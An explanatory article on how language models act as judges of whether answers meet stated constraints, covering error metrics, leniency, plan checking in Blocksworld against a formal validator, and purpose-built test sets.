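# LLM judges as checkers of physical and logical constraints

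## What a constraint judge does and how its accuracy is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. An LLM acts as a judge when it reads an answer written by a person or another model and decides whether the answer is acceptable. Judges score entries in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and supply scores for training new models. Some judges grade an answer as a whole, while a constraint judge decides whether it meets one stated condition, such as a price limit or a list of permitted tools.

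Suppose someone asks an assistant to plan a dinner for six. The dinner can cost at most £60, any course with meat needs a meat-free version, and the oven is broken, so the cook has only two gas rings. These conditions are constraints on the request. The price limit is arithmetic, the meat rule is logical (an if-then statement), and the broken oven is physical.

The assistant proposes mushroom soup, a beef stew with a bean stew beside it, and a baked cheesecake, with a shopping list that comes to £57. A program then calls the judge three times, each time with the request, the full answer and one constraint. The judge returns a short reason and a yes or no for each call. A sound judge adds up the list and returns yes for the budget. It also returns yes for the meat rule, because of the bean stew, but no for the third constraint, because the cheesecake needs an oven.

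With x for the request, y for the answer and c for the constraint, the judge is a function:

J(x, y, c) = 1 if the verdict is "satisfied", 0 if it is "violated"

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) define the task in the same way in *RubricEval*, a test set for judges, with one prompt that joins the three texts. They ask the judge to give its reason before its verdict. A language model writes from left to right, so the reason can affect the verdict only if it comes first.

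J is only the judge's decision. To test a judge, researchers also need a reference label, a value they take as correct, for every triple of request, answer and constraint. The label can come from a program, a person, or the way someone built the answer.

### From whole answers to single constraints

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the first systematic study of LLM judges and described three set-ups. The judge can pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or grade with a reference solution. Excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human voters about which answer was better more than 80% of the time, about as often as the voters agreed with each other. It was much less reliable at judging whether answers were correct. In a small test with ten maths questions, each run twice with the answers in swapped order,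 GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 runs, even on problems it could solve by itself. This fell to 3 runs when GPT-4 first wrote its own solution and was then shown it as a reference.

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) did without a judge. Their benchmark, IFEval, includes only constraints that ordinary code can test, so its scores do not depend on the quality of an evaluating model. Two months later, in *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) used a judge but asked it narrower questions. One of their requests asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each opening with the word "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. Experts split this request into eight yes/no questions, including whether there are exactly ten reviews and whether each is one sentence long. A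 single two-sentence review makes the second answer "no". The benchmark has 500 requests and 2,250 such questions, and later work calls the list of questions for one request a rubric.

A model can also split a request into constraints. *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM* (Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to divide real users' requests into a task, its context and a list of constraints. People then checked 302 of the results by hand. A bad split changes what the judge checks. For example, the meat rule in the dinner request is a single constraint. If someone splits it into "a course contains meat" and "there is a meat-free version", a fully vegetarian menu fails the first.

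Once the verdicts are in, there are two usual ways to combine them. For a request with m constraints:

- all must pass: the answer scores 1 if every J(x, y, c) is 1, and otherwise 0
- share that pass: the answer scores the sum of its verdicts divided by m

The dinner menu scores 0 by the first rule and 2/3 by the second. Qin and colleagues use the second rule, dividing the number of "yes" answers across the whole benchmark by the total number of questions, so a request with many constraints counts for more than one with few.

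The score varies considerably depending on whether it counts individual constraints or whole requests. GPT-4 met 91.9% of the constraints in the user requests that Ferraz and colleagues collected, but it met every constraint in only 78.8% of the requests. The gap widens as the number of constraints grows. A model that meets each constraint independently with probability 0.95 will meet all ten constraints in a request about 60% of the time.

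### What code can settle, and what it cannot

IFEval lists 25 types of constraint that a programmatic checker can test, such as word counts, required keywords, valid JSON and a ban on commas. The code still makes mistakes. If the request says to end an email with a certain postscript and the model puts the postscript in bold, the asterisks break a simple string match, and the checker rejects a good answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose check, which tries eight versions of the response (the original, formatting removed, first line removed, last line removed, and combinations of these removals) and accepts if any version passes. The loose check can wrongly accept a response that is too long, because removing the first line may bring it under the word limit. GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts on the strict check and 79.3% on the loose one.

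A larger limitation is that few real constraints are of this kind. Ferraz and colleagues found that only 6.3% of the constraints in their users' requests fell under the 25 types, and 11 of the types never appeared.

The budget in the dinner request is a borderline case. Code can add up the prices once it has found them in the text, but the sum does not guarantee that a shop sells beef at the listed price.

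Checking whether an answer follows the rules of a puzzle, or whether the steps of a plan are valid, requires a formal model of the problem, which describes the possible states, the permitted actions and what each action changes. A program can then replay a proposed plan step by step and report the first illegal move. The meat rule can be checked this way once someone has encoded the menu as courses, versions and ingredients. The verdict is exact with respect to the model, but errors can still enter if the model misdescribes the problem or if translating the answer from prose into the model changes its meaning.

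A checker also has to know that a baked cheesecake needs an oven, because the request doesn't say so. Whether the rest of the menu is feasible is harder to decide, since it needs three pots and there are only two gas rings. A cook would probably make the soup early and reheat it, but no short program can decide whether that is good enough, so a person or a language model has to. Judges are therefore most useful in the cases where a reference label is hardest to get.

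### Counting the errors

A judge can go wrong in two ways. A false acceptance is a verdict of "satisfied" on an answer that violates the constraint. A false rejection is a verdict of "violated" on an answer that satisfies it. Take 100 answers, of which 80 satisfy their constraint and 20 violate it, and a lenient judge that accepts all 80 good answers and 15 of the 20 bad ones:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
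|---|---|---|
| Answer satisfies (80) | 80 true acceptances (TA) | 0 false rejections (FR) |
| Answer violates (20) | 15 false acceptances (FA) | 5 true rejections (TR) |

Accuracy, or raw agreement, is the share of correct verdicts:

accuracy = (TA + TR) / 100 = (80 + 5) / 100 = 85%

Balanced accuracy works out the share of correct verdicts separately for satisfying and violating answers, and then averages the two:

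balanced accuracy = ½ × [TA / (TA + FR) + TR / (TR + FA)] = ½ × [80/80 + 5/20] = 62.5%

The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (of the answers that got this verdict, the share that deserved it) and recall (of the answers that deserved this verdict, the share that got it). Macro F1 averages the F1 of the "satisfied" class and the F1 of the "violated" class:

macro F1 = ½ × [2TA / (2TA + FA + FR) + 2TR / (2TR + FA + FR)] = ½ × [160/175 + 10/25] ≈ 0.66

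Cohen's kappa starts from the observed agreement P<sub>o</sub>, here 0.85, and takes away the agreement P<sub>e</sub> that two raters would reach by chance if each kept its own rate of acceptance. The judge accepts 95% of answers and the reference labels accept 80%. By chance they would agree on "satisfied" with probability 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 and on "violated" with probability 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, which makes P<sub>e</sub> = 0.77:

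kappa = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>) = (0.85 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.35

On the conventional verbal scale, which Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, also use, 0.35 is only "fair" agreement.

The table below uses the same 100 answers to show how much the measures differ. It adds a judge that accepts everything and an even-handed one that accepts 68 of the 80 good answers and rejects 17 of the 20 bad ones.

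| Judge | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80% | 50% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Lenient | 85% | 62.5% | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Even-handed | 85% | 85% | 0.80 | 0.60 |

### Why raw agreement flatters a lenient judge

When most answers satisfy the constraint, most of a judge's accuracy comes from accepting answers. The lenient judge in the table scores 85%, only five points more than a judge that accepts every answer, and the difference comes from its five correct rejections. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad answers, it would score 62.5% if it accepted each kind at the same rate as before.

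Real test sets are often this lopsided. In the one that Ferraz and colleagues built for judges of constraints, 81.4% of the answers satisfy their constraints. The imbalance is greater in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), in which 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs by school pupils. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly those rates would be about 91% accurate, slightly worse than accepting everything, which gives 92.5%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. By the same arithmetic, its accuracy would be about 81% and its balanced accuracy about 69%, against roughly 60% for the typical judge. Someone choosing by accuracy would therefore rank it below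 judges that accept three quarters of the invalid feedback. These models judged code feedback rather than constraints, but the same arithmetic applies to constraint checking.

Leniency also distorts the pass rates that judges produce. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, write the measured rate as a straight line in the true one. For the lenient judge of the example:

measured pass rate = 1 × true rate + 0.75 × (1 − true rate)

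When a model's true rate of satisfying the constraints rises from 40% to 80%, the rate measured by the judge rises only from 85% to 95%. The slope of the line relating the measured rate to the true rate, here 0.25, equals the judge's accuracy on satisfying answers plus its accuracy on violating answers minus 1. Balanced accuracy is the same quantity rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and Collot and colleagues base their argument for using it on this relationship. In their 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing the judge by balanced accuracy identified the one that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro F1 and 67.5% for accuracy.

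*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring a judge's two accuracies on a sample with human labels and using them to estimate the true pass rate from the raw one. In the example, this corrects a measured 95% to (0.95 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 80%, which is the true rate. No correction is possible for a judge that accepts everything, because its measured pass rate is 100% whatever the true rate is. The method also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same from one answering model to the next. Jain and colleagues, who use a related correction, call this a strong assumption. The judge's prompt alone can change its error rates. On two sets of questions about videos, *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that worked examples skewed towards acceptance pushed a judge's acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above the human consensus, while an equal skew towards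 rejection left it roughly unchanged.

Collot and colleagues argue against using kappa to choose judges because it measures consistency between two raters rather than correctness, and because it shifts with the mix of good and bad answers. Their argument seems correct when a program supplies the reference label. When the labels come from people who disagree among themselves, kappa is still useful because it puts the judge and the people on one scale. Han and colleagues use it this way, comparing each judge's kappa with human raters to the raters' kappa with one another. Han and colleagues also warn against relying on correlation, another common statistic, because a judge that marks every answer down by the same amount can correlate perfectly with people and still give the wrong scores.

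Balanced accuracy hides the direction of a judge's errors. A lenient judge that accepts every good answer and three quarters of the bad ones scores 62.5%, as does a harsh judge that rejects every bad answer and three quarters of the good ones. Their errors have very different effects, especially under the all-must-pass rule. If errors are independent, the lenient judge would pass an answer with three violations about 42% of the time (0.75 cubed), while the harsh judge would pass a faultless answer to a three-constraint request less than 2% of the time. It is therefore better to report both error rates alongside balanced accuracy.

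Some papers instead report what share of a judge's errors are of each type. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges of worked solutions, about 60–65% of the three best judges' mistakes were false acceptances. This suggests the judges are lenient, but this share depends on how many of the answers in the test were wrong, so it cannot replace a false-acceptance rate.

### Forced answers

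All of this concerns whether the judge's verdict matches the reference label, but checking can also fail when every verdict is correct. Suppose the assistant replies to the dinner request by suggesting an apple for each of the six guests. Six apples cost far less than £60, contain no meat for the meat rule to apply to, and don't need the oven. A perfect judge would mark all three constraints "satisfied", even though an apple each is not enough for dinner.

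A forced answer meets the wording of a constraint in a contrived way but serves the request badly or not at all. Some answers meet the constraint and answer the request, some do only one of these, and some do neither.

| | Serves as a dinner for six | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all constraints | soup, two stews, fresh fruit | an apple each |
| Violates one | soup, two stews, baked cheesecake | a baked apple each |

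None of the accuracy measures in the previous tables count the apple as a mistake, because it meets each constraint and the judge is right to accept it. Whether anyone notices the problem depends on what the list of constraints includes. Qin and colleagues usually include the request itself, so for a task that asks for a questionnaire, their first question is whether the text is a questionnaire. Ferraz and colleagues separate the task from the constraints and judge only the latter, so they had to check quality by other means.

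In Ferraz and colleagues' method, a model revises its answer until a critic finds no violated constraint or the maximum number of rounds is reached. On IFEval, with the loose code check as critic, 80.4% of requests had every constraint met, against 60.1% for a plain prompt that told the model to follow all the constraints. But when a second model compared each revised answer with the original for overall quality, the revision lost 30.6% of the comparisons and won 20.4%. On the real users' requests, where GPT-4-Turbo acted as critic, revisions won 33.3% and lost 22.2%. Ferraz and colleagues attribute the difference to IFEval's harder and sometimes unachievable constraints. These results are only suggestive, because the study did not count forced answers and relied on a model to judge quality.

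## Verdicts on plans and puzzles compared with a formal checker

Plans and puzzles give the cleanest test of a judge because a program can compute the reference label exactly. A plan is a list of actions. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses the standard definition, under which a plan is valid only if each action is possible when it is reached and the goal holds at the end. Researchers usually write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which they use to specify each action's preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and effects (what the action changes).

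A validator replays the plan against these rules, and the one in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) also checks the syntax of each action. The usual validator is VAL, which *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) also uses as a training signal. VAL is sound, meaning it never accepts an invalid plan, and it never rejects a valid one.

### Keeping track of the state

Blocksworld is a toy problem with blocks, a table and a hand that can hold one block at a time. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard four actions. A block is "clear" when nothing lies on it.

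| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| pick up X | X is on the table, X is clear, hand is empty | hand holds X |
| put down X | hand holds X | X is on the table and clear, hand is empty |
| unstack X from Y | X is on Y, X is clear, hand is empty | hand holds X, Y is clear |
| stack X on Y | hand holds X, Y is clear | X is on Y and clear, Y is no longer clear, hand is empty |

Suppose block A is on block B, while B and C stand on the table. The goal is to have B on C. A model proposes picking up B and then stacking it on C. The plan looks sensible and ends with B on C, but its first action is illegal because B isn't clear while A is on it. The formal checker VAL stops at that action and reports the unmet precondition.

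A valid plan moves A out of the way first:

| Step | Do the preconditions hold? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | | A on B; B and C on the table; A and C clear; hand empty |
| unstack A from B | yes | hand holds A; B and C on the table and clear |
| put down A | yes | A, B and C on the table and clear; hand empty |
| pick up B | yes | hand holds B; A and C on the table and clear |
| stack B on C | yes | B on C; A and C on the table; A and B clear; hand empty |

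"Pick up B" appears in both plans. It is illegal as the first move and legal as the third, so a judge can't decide whether it is legal from the action alone. The judge also has to infer from "A is on B" that B is blocked, and drop that inference once A has moved.

In longer plans, checking an action may require a fact from several steps earlier. In one check from Bohnet and colleagues, the model detects that the ninth action picks up a block that the sixth had covered. In another, the model's running list of facts records a block as both clear and not clear, but the verdict is still correct because no later action touches that block.

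### GPT-4 judging its own plans in 2023

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) used GPT-4 both to write plans for 100 Blocksworld problems and to judge them. When the judge found a fault, it gave feedback and the planner wrote another plan. The loop ended when the judge accepted a plan or after 15 rounds, and VAL, a formal plan checker, then labelled the final plan.

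| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Plan is valid (55) | 54 | 1 |
| Plan is invalid (45) | 38 | 7 |

The judge was right about 61 of the 100 plans. It accepted nearly all the valid ones, but also 84% of the invalid ones, so 38 of the 92 plans it accepted (41%) would have failed. By the measures in the previous section, its balanced accuracy was 57% and its kappa about 0.15.

The 84% probably overstates how lenient the judge was. When the judge rejected an invalid plan, the solver usually tried again and the rejected plan dropped out of the count, but every invalid plan the judge accepted stayed in. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one invalid plan in five, with independent errors, and the solver never solves a particular problem. The judge would reject all 15 attempts only about 4% of the time (0.8<sup>15</sup>), so its false-acceptance rate on such problems would appear to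 be 96%.

The average number of rounds in the loop, 3.48, gives rough bounds on the real rate at which the judge accepted invalid plans. At that average, the judge checked about 348 plans and rejected about 256 of them. Valmeekam and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected plans were invalid. If all but the one known false rejection were, the judge accepted 38 of about 293 invalid plans, or 13%. If it also rejected many valid plans, the rate would be higher, up to the original 84%.

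The selection doesn't affect the 41%, which is the failure rate a user of the loop would face. The loop solved 55 problems with GPT-4 as judge and 88 with VAL, compared with 40 for a single attempt. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that even the gain from 40 to 55 may come partly from the extra attempts.

### Three more kinds of problem

The same group then measured GPT-4's verdicts on larger sets of proposed answers in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024). They added two puzzles. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. They also used Mystery Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with misleading names, such as an action called "succumb" that requires "pain".

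| Problem | Accuracy | False acceptances | False rejections | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 87.0% | 10.4% (320 of 3,071) | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) | 84% |
| Graph colouring | 72.4% | 6.5% (25 of 382) | 95.8% (113 of 118) | 49% |
| Blocksworld | 71.8% | 18.6% (64 of 345) | 15.5% (24 of 155) | 83% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 79.6% | 0.5% (2 of 397) | 97.1% (100 of 103) | 51% |

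The balanced accuracies follow from the two error rates. The Blocksworld row contains a mistake, since 88 errors in 500 verdicts would give an accuracy of 82.4%, not the printed 71.8%. If the error counts are correct, GPT-4 accepted fewer than one in five invalid Blocksworld plans. That rate is close to the lower bound for the 2023 loop, which suggests that selection produced much of the 84%.

On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected almost every answer, including nearly all the correct ones. Rejecting every colouring would have been right 76.4% of the time, four percentage points more often than GPT-4 was. Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanations often cited links that didn't exist in the graph while missing the real violation.

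They then ran the full loop on 100 problems of each kind with GPT-4 as judge, and again with a sound checker instead. The last column shows a simpler set-up without feedback, in which GPT-4 answered the original question up to 15 times, stopping if the checker accepted an answer.

| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 as judge | Sound checker that reports the first error | Sound checker, 15 fresh attempts |
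|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

The fall from 16% to 2% in graph colouring would be expected from the false rejections, since GPT-4 rejected correct colourings and then replaced them with worse ones. A sound checker can't do this, because it accepts the first correct answer. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from making many guesses and reliably picking the right one, and that the content of the feedback matters little. This fits the results for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld well, but in Blocksworld, feedback on the first error gave a 19-point improvement over fresh attempts.

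### Is checking easier than solving?

People who expect judges to work well often argue that solving requires searching through many possibilities, while checking requires looking at only one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a deduction as a path through a network of statements. The solver has to find a path from the premises to the conclusion, while the judge only has to test whether a given path is valid. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), anyone with a checker can turn it into a solver by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the extra work in solving is the search. If this also holds for language models, a judge can recognise a good answer that it could not have found, and repeatedly generating and judging answers should work better than using the solver alone.

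Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, replies that these results are about algorithms, and that a language model doesn't run one. On his account, it writes both plans and verdicts by "approximate retrieval", piecing together likely text from its training data. It therefore has no procedure that guarantees a correct check, and it is irrelevant that checking takes less computation than planning. He would have the model suggest answers and an external checker certify them. Mystery Blocksworld, which changes the names used in Blocksworld problems, seems to support him. The new names don't affect VAL, but GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 valid plans that used them.

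The complexity argument also has limits. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has many correct answers, producing one can be easier than checking one. For example, drawing two networks with different structures is easy, but telling whether two given networks have the same structure can be hard.

Blocksworld is also easy to solve if the length of the plan doesn't matter. A planner can put every block on the table, then build the required towers from the bottom up. This needs no search, so complexity theory gives little reason to expect a large advantage for the judge. The argument for such an advantage is much stronger in Sudoku.

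### When the judge writes out each state

Results from 2025 have weakened the claim that models make their plans worse by checking them. Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated the self-checking loop with models from October 2024. They told the judge to carry out the procedure from the Blocksworld table above in text, going through the plan one action at a time, copying out the preconditions, comparing them with the current state and writing down the new state.

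On 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% in one attempt and 85.5% when it checked its own plans. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised this to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with the formal checker VAL as judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 68.0% to 89.5%. The much smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve on Blocksworld problems.

Bohnet and colleagues also removed parts of the judge's prompt, using 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks:

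| Judge's prompt | First attempt | After ten rounds of checking |
|---|---|---|
| rules of Blocksworld and the three steps for each action | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| the three steps, without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| only told to verify each action | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| only told to reason about the plan | 56.1% | 57.5% |

Nearly all the gain depended on checking the actions one by one. The 2023 judge received the rules of Blocksworld but no instructions on how to check, so its poor results may be due as much to the prompt as to the model. A further test also suggests that the prompt matters: with prompts from the earlier studies and the problems in ordinary English, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved only from 18.5% to 19.2%.

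The loop's success rate is still an incomplete measure of the judge. On Mystery Blocksworld, where the names are misleading, Gemini reached 37.8% with its own verdicts and 37.3% with VAL's, but these similar rates don't establish that its verdicts were nearly as accurate as VAL's. About 62% of the problems ended without a valid plan in both cases, and if the judge wrongly accepted a plan for a problem the solver would never have solved, the success rate would be the same. The error would still matter to someone acting on the verdicts, since VAL would have reported a failure. Bohnet and colleagues report that false acceptances were the most common error on ordinary Blocksworld and that false rejections were very rare.

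Kambhampati's argument therefore needs narrowing. A model can follow a checking procedure well enough to improve its own plans, at least on short problems with explicit rules. But it can still make an error at any step, so the risk grows with the length of the plan. At 99% accuracy per action, it would check a 50-action plan without an error only 61% of the time.

### One model checking another

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared how 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters judged their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families. The nine problem sets included Sudoku and 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions.

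To measure how useful a judge is, Lu and colleagues imagine that the solver keeps producing fresh answers until the judge accepts one. In the limit, the share of correct answers among those accepted is the judge's precision. They define verifier gain as this precision minus the solver's own accuracy. With p for the solver's accuracy, t for the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and f for its false-acceptance rate:

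verifier gain = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f) − p

The gain is positive whenever t is larger than f, unless the solver is always right or always wrong, so a judge that makes many errors can still help. With GPT-4's Blocksworld rates from 2024 (t = 0.845, f = 0.186) and a solver that is right 40% of the time, precision is 75% and the gain is 35 points. The actual loop gained only 15 points, probably in part because the solver could not solve some problems, and each new attempt at those only gave the judge another chance to accept a bad plan.

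Across the 37 models, judges helped least when they checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from another model family. Better solvers didn't gain more from checking themselves. Judges accepted wrong answers more often when the solver's answers were more like their own.

Training for reasoning widened this difference. In the Qwen3 family, it made the models much better solvers and better judges of other families, but also more likely to accept their own mistakes. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models have already checked their work while solving. An error that survives that check may well survive another by the same model. Phrases that indicate checking, such as "let me check", appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

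Judges did best relative to solvers on Sudoku, 3SAT and school mathematics. They added less on factual questions, where a judge needs the same knowledge as the solver, and on matrix multiplication, where there is no quick way to check the result. This is roughly the pattern that complexity theory predicts, and it is some evidence against Kambhampati's view that complexity is irrelevant to language models. But the gains from self-checking were small on every type of problem, so the pattern doesn't help someone who wants a model to certify its own answers.

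*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers limited further support from advanced mathematics. Three models judged the steps of their own solutions, and they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A judge that accepted every step would be right about exactly the share written correctly, so the result shows only that the models did better than such a judge.

### Newer models and less tidy plans

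*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on household tasks such as making a sandwich. The models were given 1,408 actions by people controlling a simulated robot and were asked to flag steps that were unnecessary, contradictory or missing. OpenAI's o4-mini found 80% of the faults, and 93% of its flags were right. DeepSeek-R1 raised no false alarms but found only 68% of the faults. A simple rule-based program found 22%.

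The labels in this study came from people, who counted wasteful steps as faults even when the robot could carry them out, so the results aren't directly comparable with tests against VAL. Some of the errors look similar to those in such tests, though. While setting a table, a person put down one plate and then picked up another. A judge marked the second pick-up as redundant, apparently mistaking the two plates for one.

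When a planner revised the actions after each critique and the judge checked them again, o4-mini's detection rate rose to between 85% and 90%, depending on the planner, while DeepSeek-R1's stayed between 62% and 68%.

Since then, some solvers have become so good at the classic problems that a judge can add little. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* that Gemini 3 Flash on its own solved 97% to 99% of the problems in four standard planning sets, one of them a version of Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 solved only 7% to 49% on the same sets. When a solver is right 97% of the time, even a perfect judge can raise its accuracy by at most three percentage points.

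Those scores came from a judge, GPT-5-mini, which compared each plan with a reference answer. To test the judge's stability, La Malfa and colleagues had it mark the same GPT-5.4 plans three times. The highest and lowest success rates differed by 6.8 points on average, and by 12 points on one set. VAL would have returned the same result each time. The judge's task was also easier than checking a plan from scratch, because it had the reference answer.

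The evidence on unaided plan checking predates the solvers whose plans would now need checking. Bohnet and colleagues' models date from 2024, and Lu and colleagues tested none of the largest commercial ones, so their results don't establish how often, if at all, today's best models make the same errors. Where a guarantee matters, a model can instead translate the plan into a formal language for a program to check. GPT-5 reached 95.9% accuracy this way in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), although some of its translations passed the check without fully capturing what the plan meant.

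## Tests with answers built to satisfy or break a constraint

Most everyday requests have no formal model for a program to check. Researchers can still know the correct verdict in advance by editing an answer until it meets or breaks a constraint, or by asking a model for one answer that complies and another that doesn't. They then count the judge's errors separately for compliant and noncompliant answers.

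In the dinner example, raising the price of the beef by £4 takes the shopping list from £57 to £61 and breaks the £60 limit. Nothing else in the answer changes, so a judge that accepts both versions has missed the violation. Researchers can also choose how many violating answers to include, which avoids the lopsided test sets described earlier.

The main risk is that an answer built to break a constraint actually satisfies it, or the reverse. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) plant violations in customer-service dialogues by changing the rules that the service agent follows. They point out that replacing "at most three options" with "only two options" creates no violation, because an agent that offers two options still obeys the original rule.

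### Adding up meals, schedules and workouts

*The Ability of Large Language Models to Evaluate Constraint-Satisfaction in Agent Responses* (Madmoni, Zait and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Arithmetic Constraint-Satisfaction dataset, built at Google DeepMind. Each of its 405 items has a request for a meal plan, a daily schedule or a workout, along with one constraint, an answer and a label. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra generated the first drafts. People then removed ambiguous details from the answers, altered some answers to control whether they met the constraint, and labelled every item. The answer satisfies the constraint in 241 items and violates it in 164.

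The checks need only elementary-school arithmetic, but the relevant numbers are often far apart in the answer. The judge can accept the calories listed for each dish, but has to calculate each day's total itself.

Madmoni and colleagues also wrote two worked examples, which they showed to the judges in half of the runs. One is a three-day trip with a budget of 150 dollars a day:

| Day | Prices in dollars | Total | Within the limit? |
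|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 + 35 + 30 + 20 + 0 + 0 + 45 | 150 | yes |
| 2 | 20 + 15 + 20 + 30 + 30 + 0 + 45 | 160 | no |
| 3 | 25 + 55 + 0 + 20 + 40 + 0 + 50 | 190 | no |

The worked solution stops after day 2 because one day over the limit is enough to break the constraint. A judge that overlooked the 15-dollar ferry on day 2 would calculate a total of 145 dollars and pass that day. If it went on to day 3, it would still reject the plan, so a correct verdict doesn't prove that the judge checked correctly.

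The table below gives the results without worked examples. Madmoni and colleagues report accuracy and F1 scores, and the error counts follow from these.

| Judge | Accuracy | False acceptances (of 164) | False rejections (of 241) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 9 (5.5%) | 3 (1.2%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.6% | 14 (8.5%) | 24 (10.0%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.4% | 28 (17.1%) | 19 (7.9%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 84.2% | 27 (16.5%) | 37 (15.4%) |
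| Llama 3 8B | 80.5% | 23 (14.0%) | 56 (23.2%) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 75.8% | 48 (29.3%) | 50 (20.7%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 72.8% | 55 (33.5%) | 55 (22.8%) |
| Mistral 7B | 68.2% | 47 (28.7%) | 82 (34.0%) |

A judge that accepted every answer would score 59.5%, less than nine points below Mistral 7B. GPT-4o was already close to the maximum score in 2024, so the dataset can show little difference between the strongest newer models.

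Madmoni and colleagues then read the explanations four judges gave for their wrong verdicts in the runs with worked examples. Of 147 errors, 32 (22%) were miscalculations. In 36 cases the judge had left out relevant items or included irrelevant ones, in nine it had miscounted, and in six it had misread a schedule. The other 64 were various logical errors. None of GPT-4o's 14 errors were miscalculations. The researchers conclude that giving these judges a calculator wouldn't be the most important improvement. They assigned each error to a single main cause by hand, so the exact shares are somewhat subjective.

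With the worked examples, accuracy rose by one to four points for the three Gemini models, stayed the same for GPT-4o and fell for all four open models. The open models also became more lenient. False acceptances rose from 14 to 27 for Llama 3 70B and from 23 to 50 for Llama 3 8B, even though the itinerary example ends in a rejection. Madmoni and colleagues suggest that the travel examples may have differed too much from the test items, but they didn't test this.

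### Answers that announce their own compliance

Some answers in the dataset open with a line such as "Here is a 2000 calorie meal plan" and then list meals that add up to more. Madmoni and colleagues call such a line a positive distractor, because it suggests that the constraint holds when it doesn't. They hypothesize that these distractors are a reason why every judge except GPT-4o had a clearly higher F1 score on satisfying answers than on violating ones, but say this needs further analysis.

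The F1 scores are weak evidence that the judges were lenient. F1 tends to be lower for the smaller class even when a judge treats both classes alike. On this dataset, a judge that was right about 90% of each kind of answer would have an F1 of 0.91 on satisfying answers and 0.88 on violating ones. The error rates in the table show that both Llama models and Mistral 7B wrongly rejected a larger share of answers than they wrongly accepted, while GPT-4o, the supposed exception to this leniency, made three times as many false acceptances as false rejections. All eight judges leaned towards acceptance only in the runs with worked examples.

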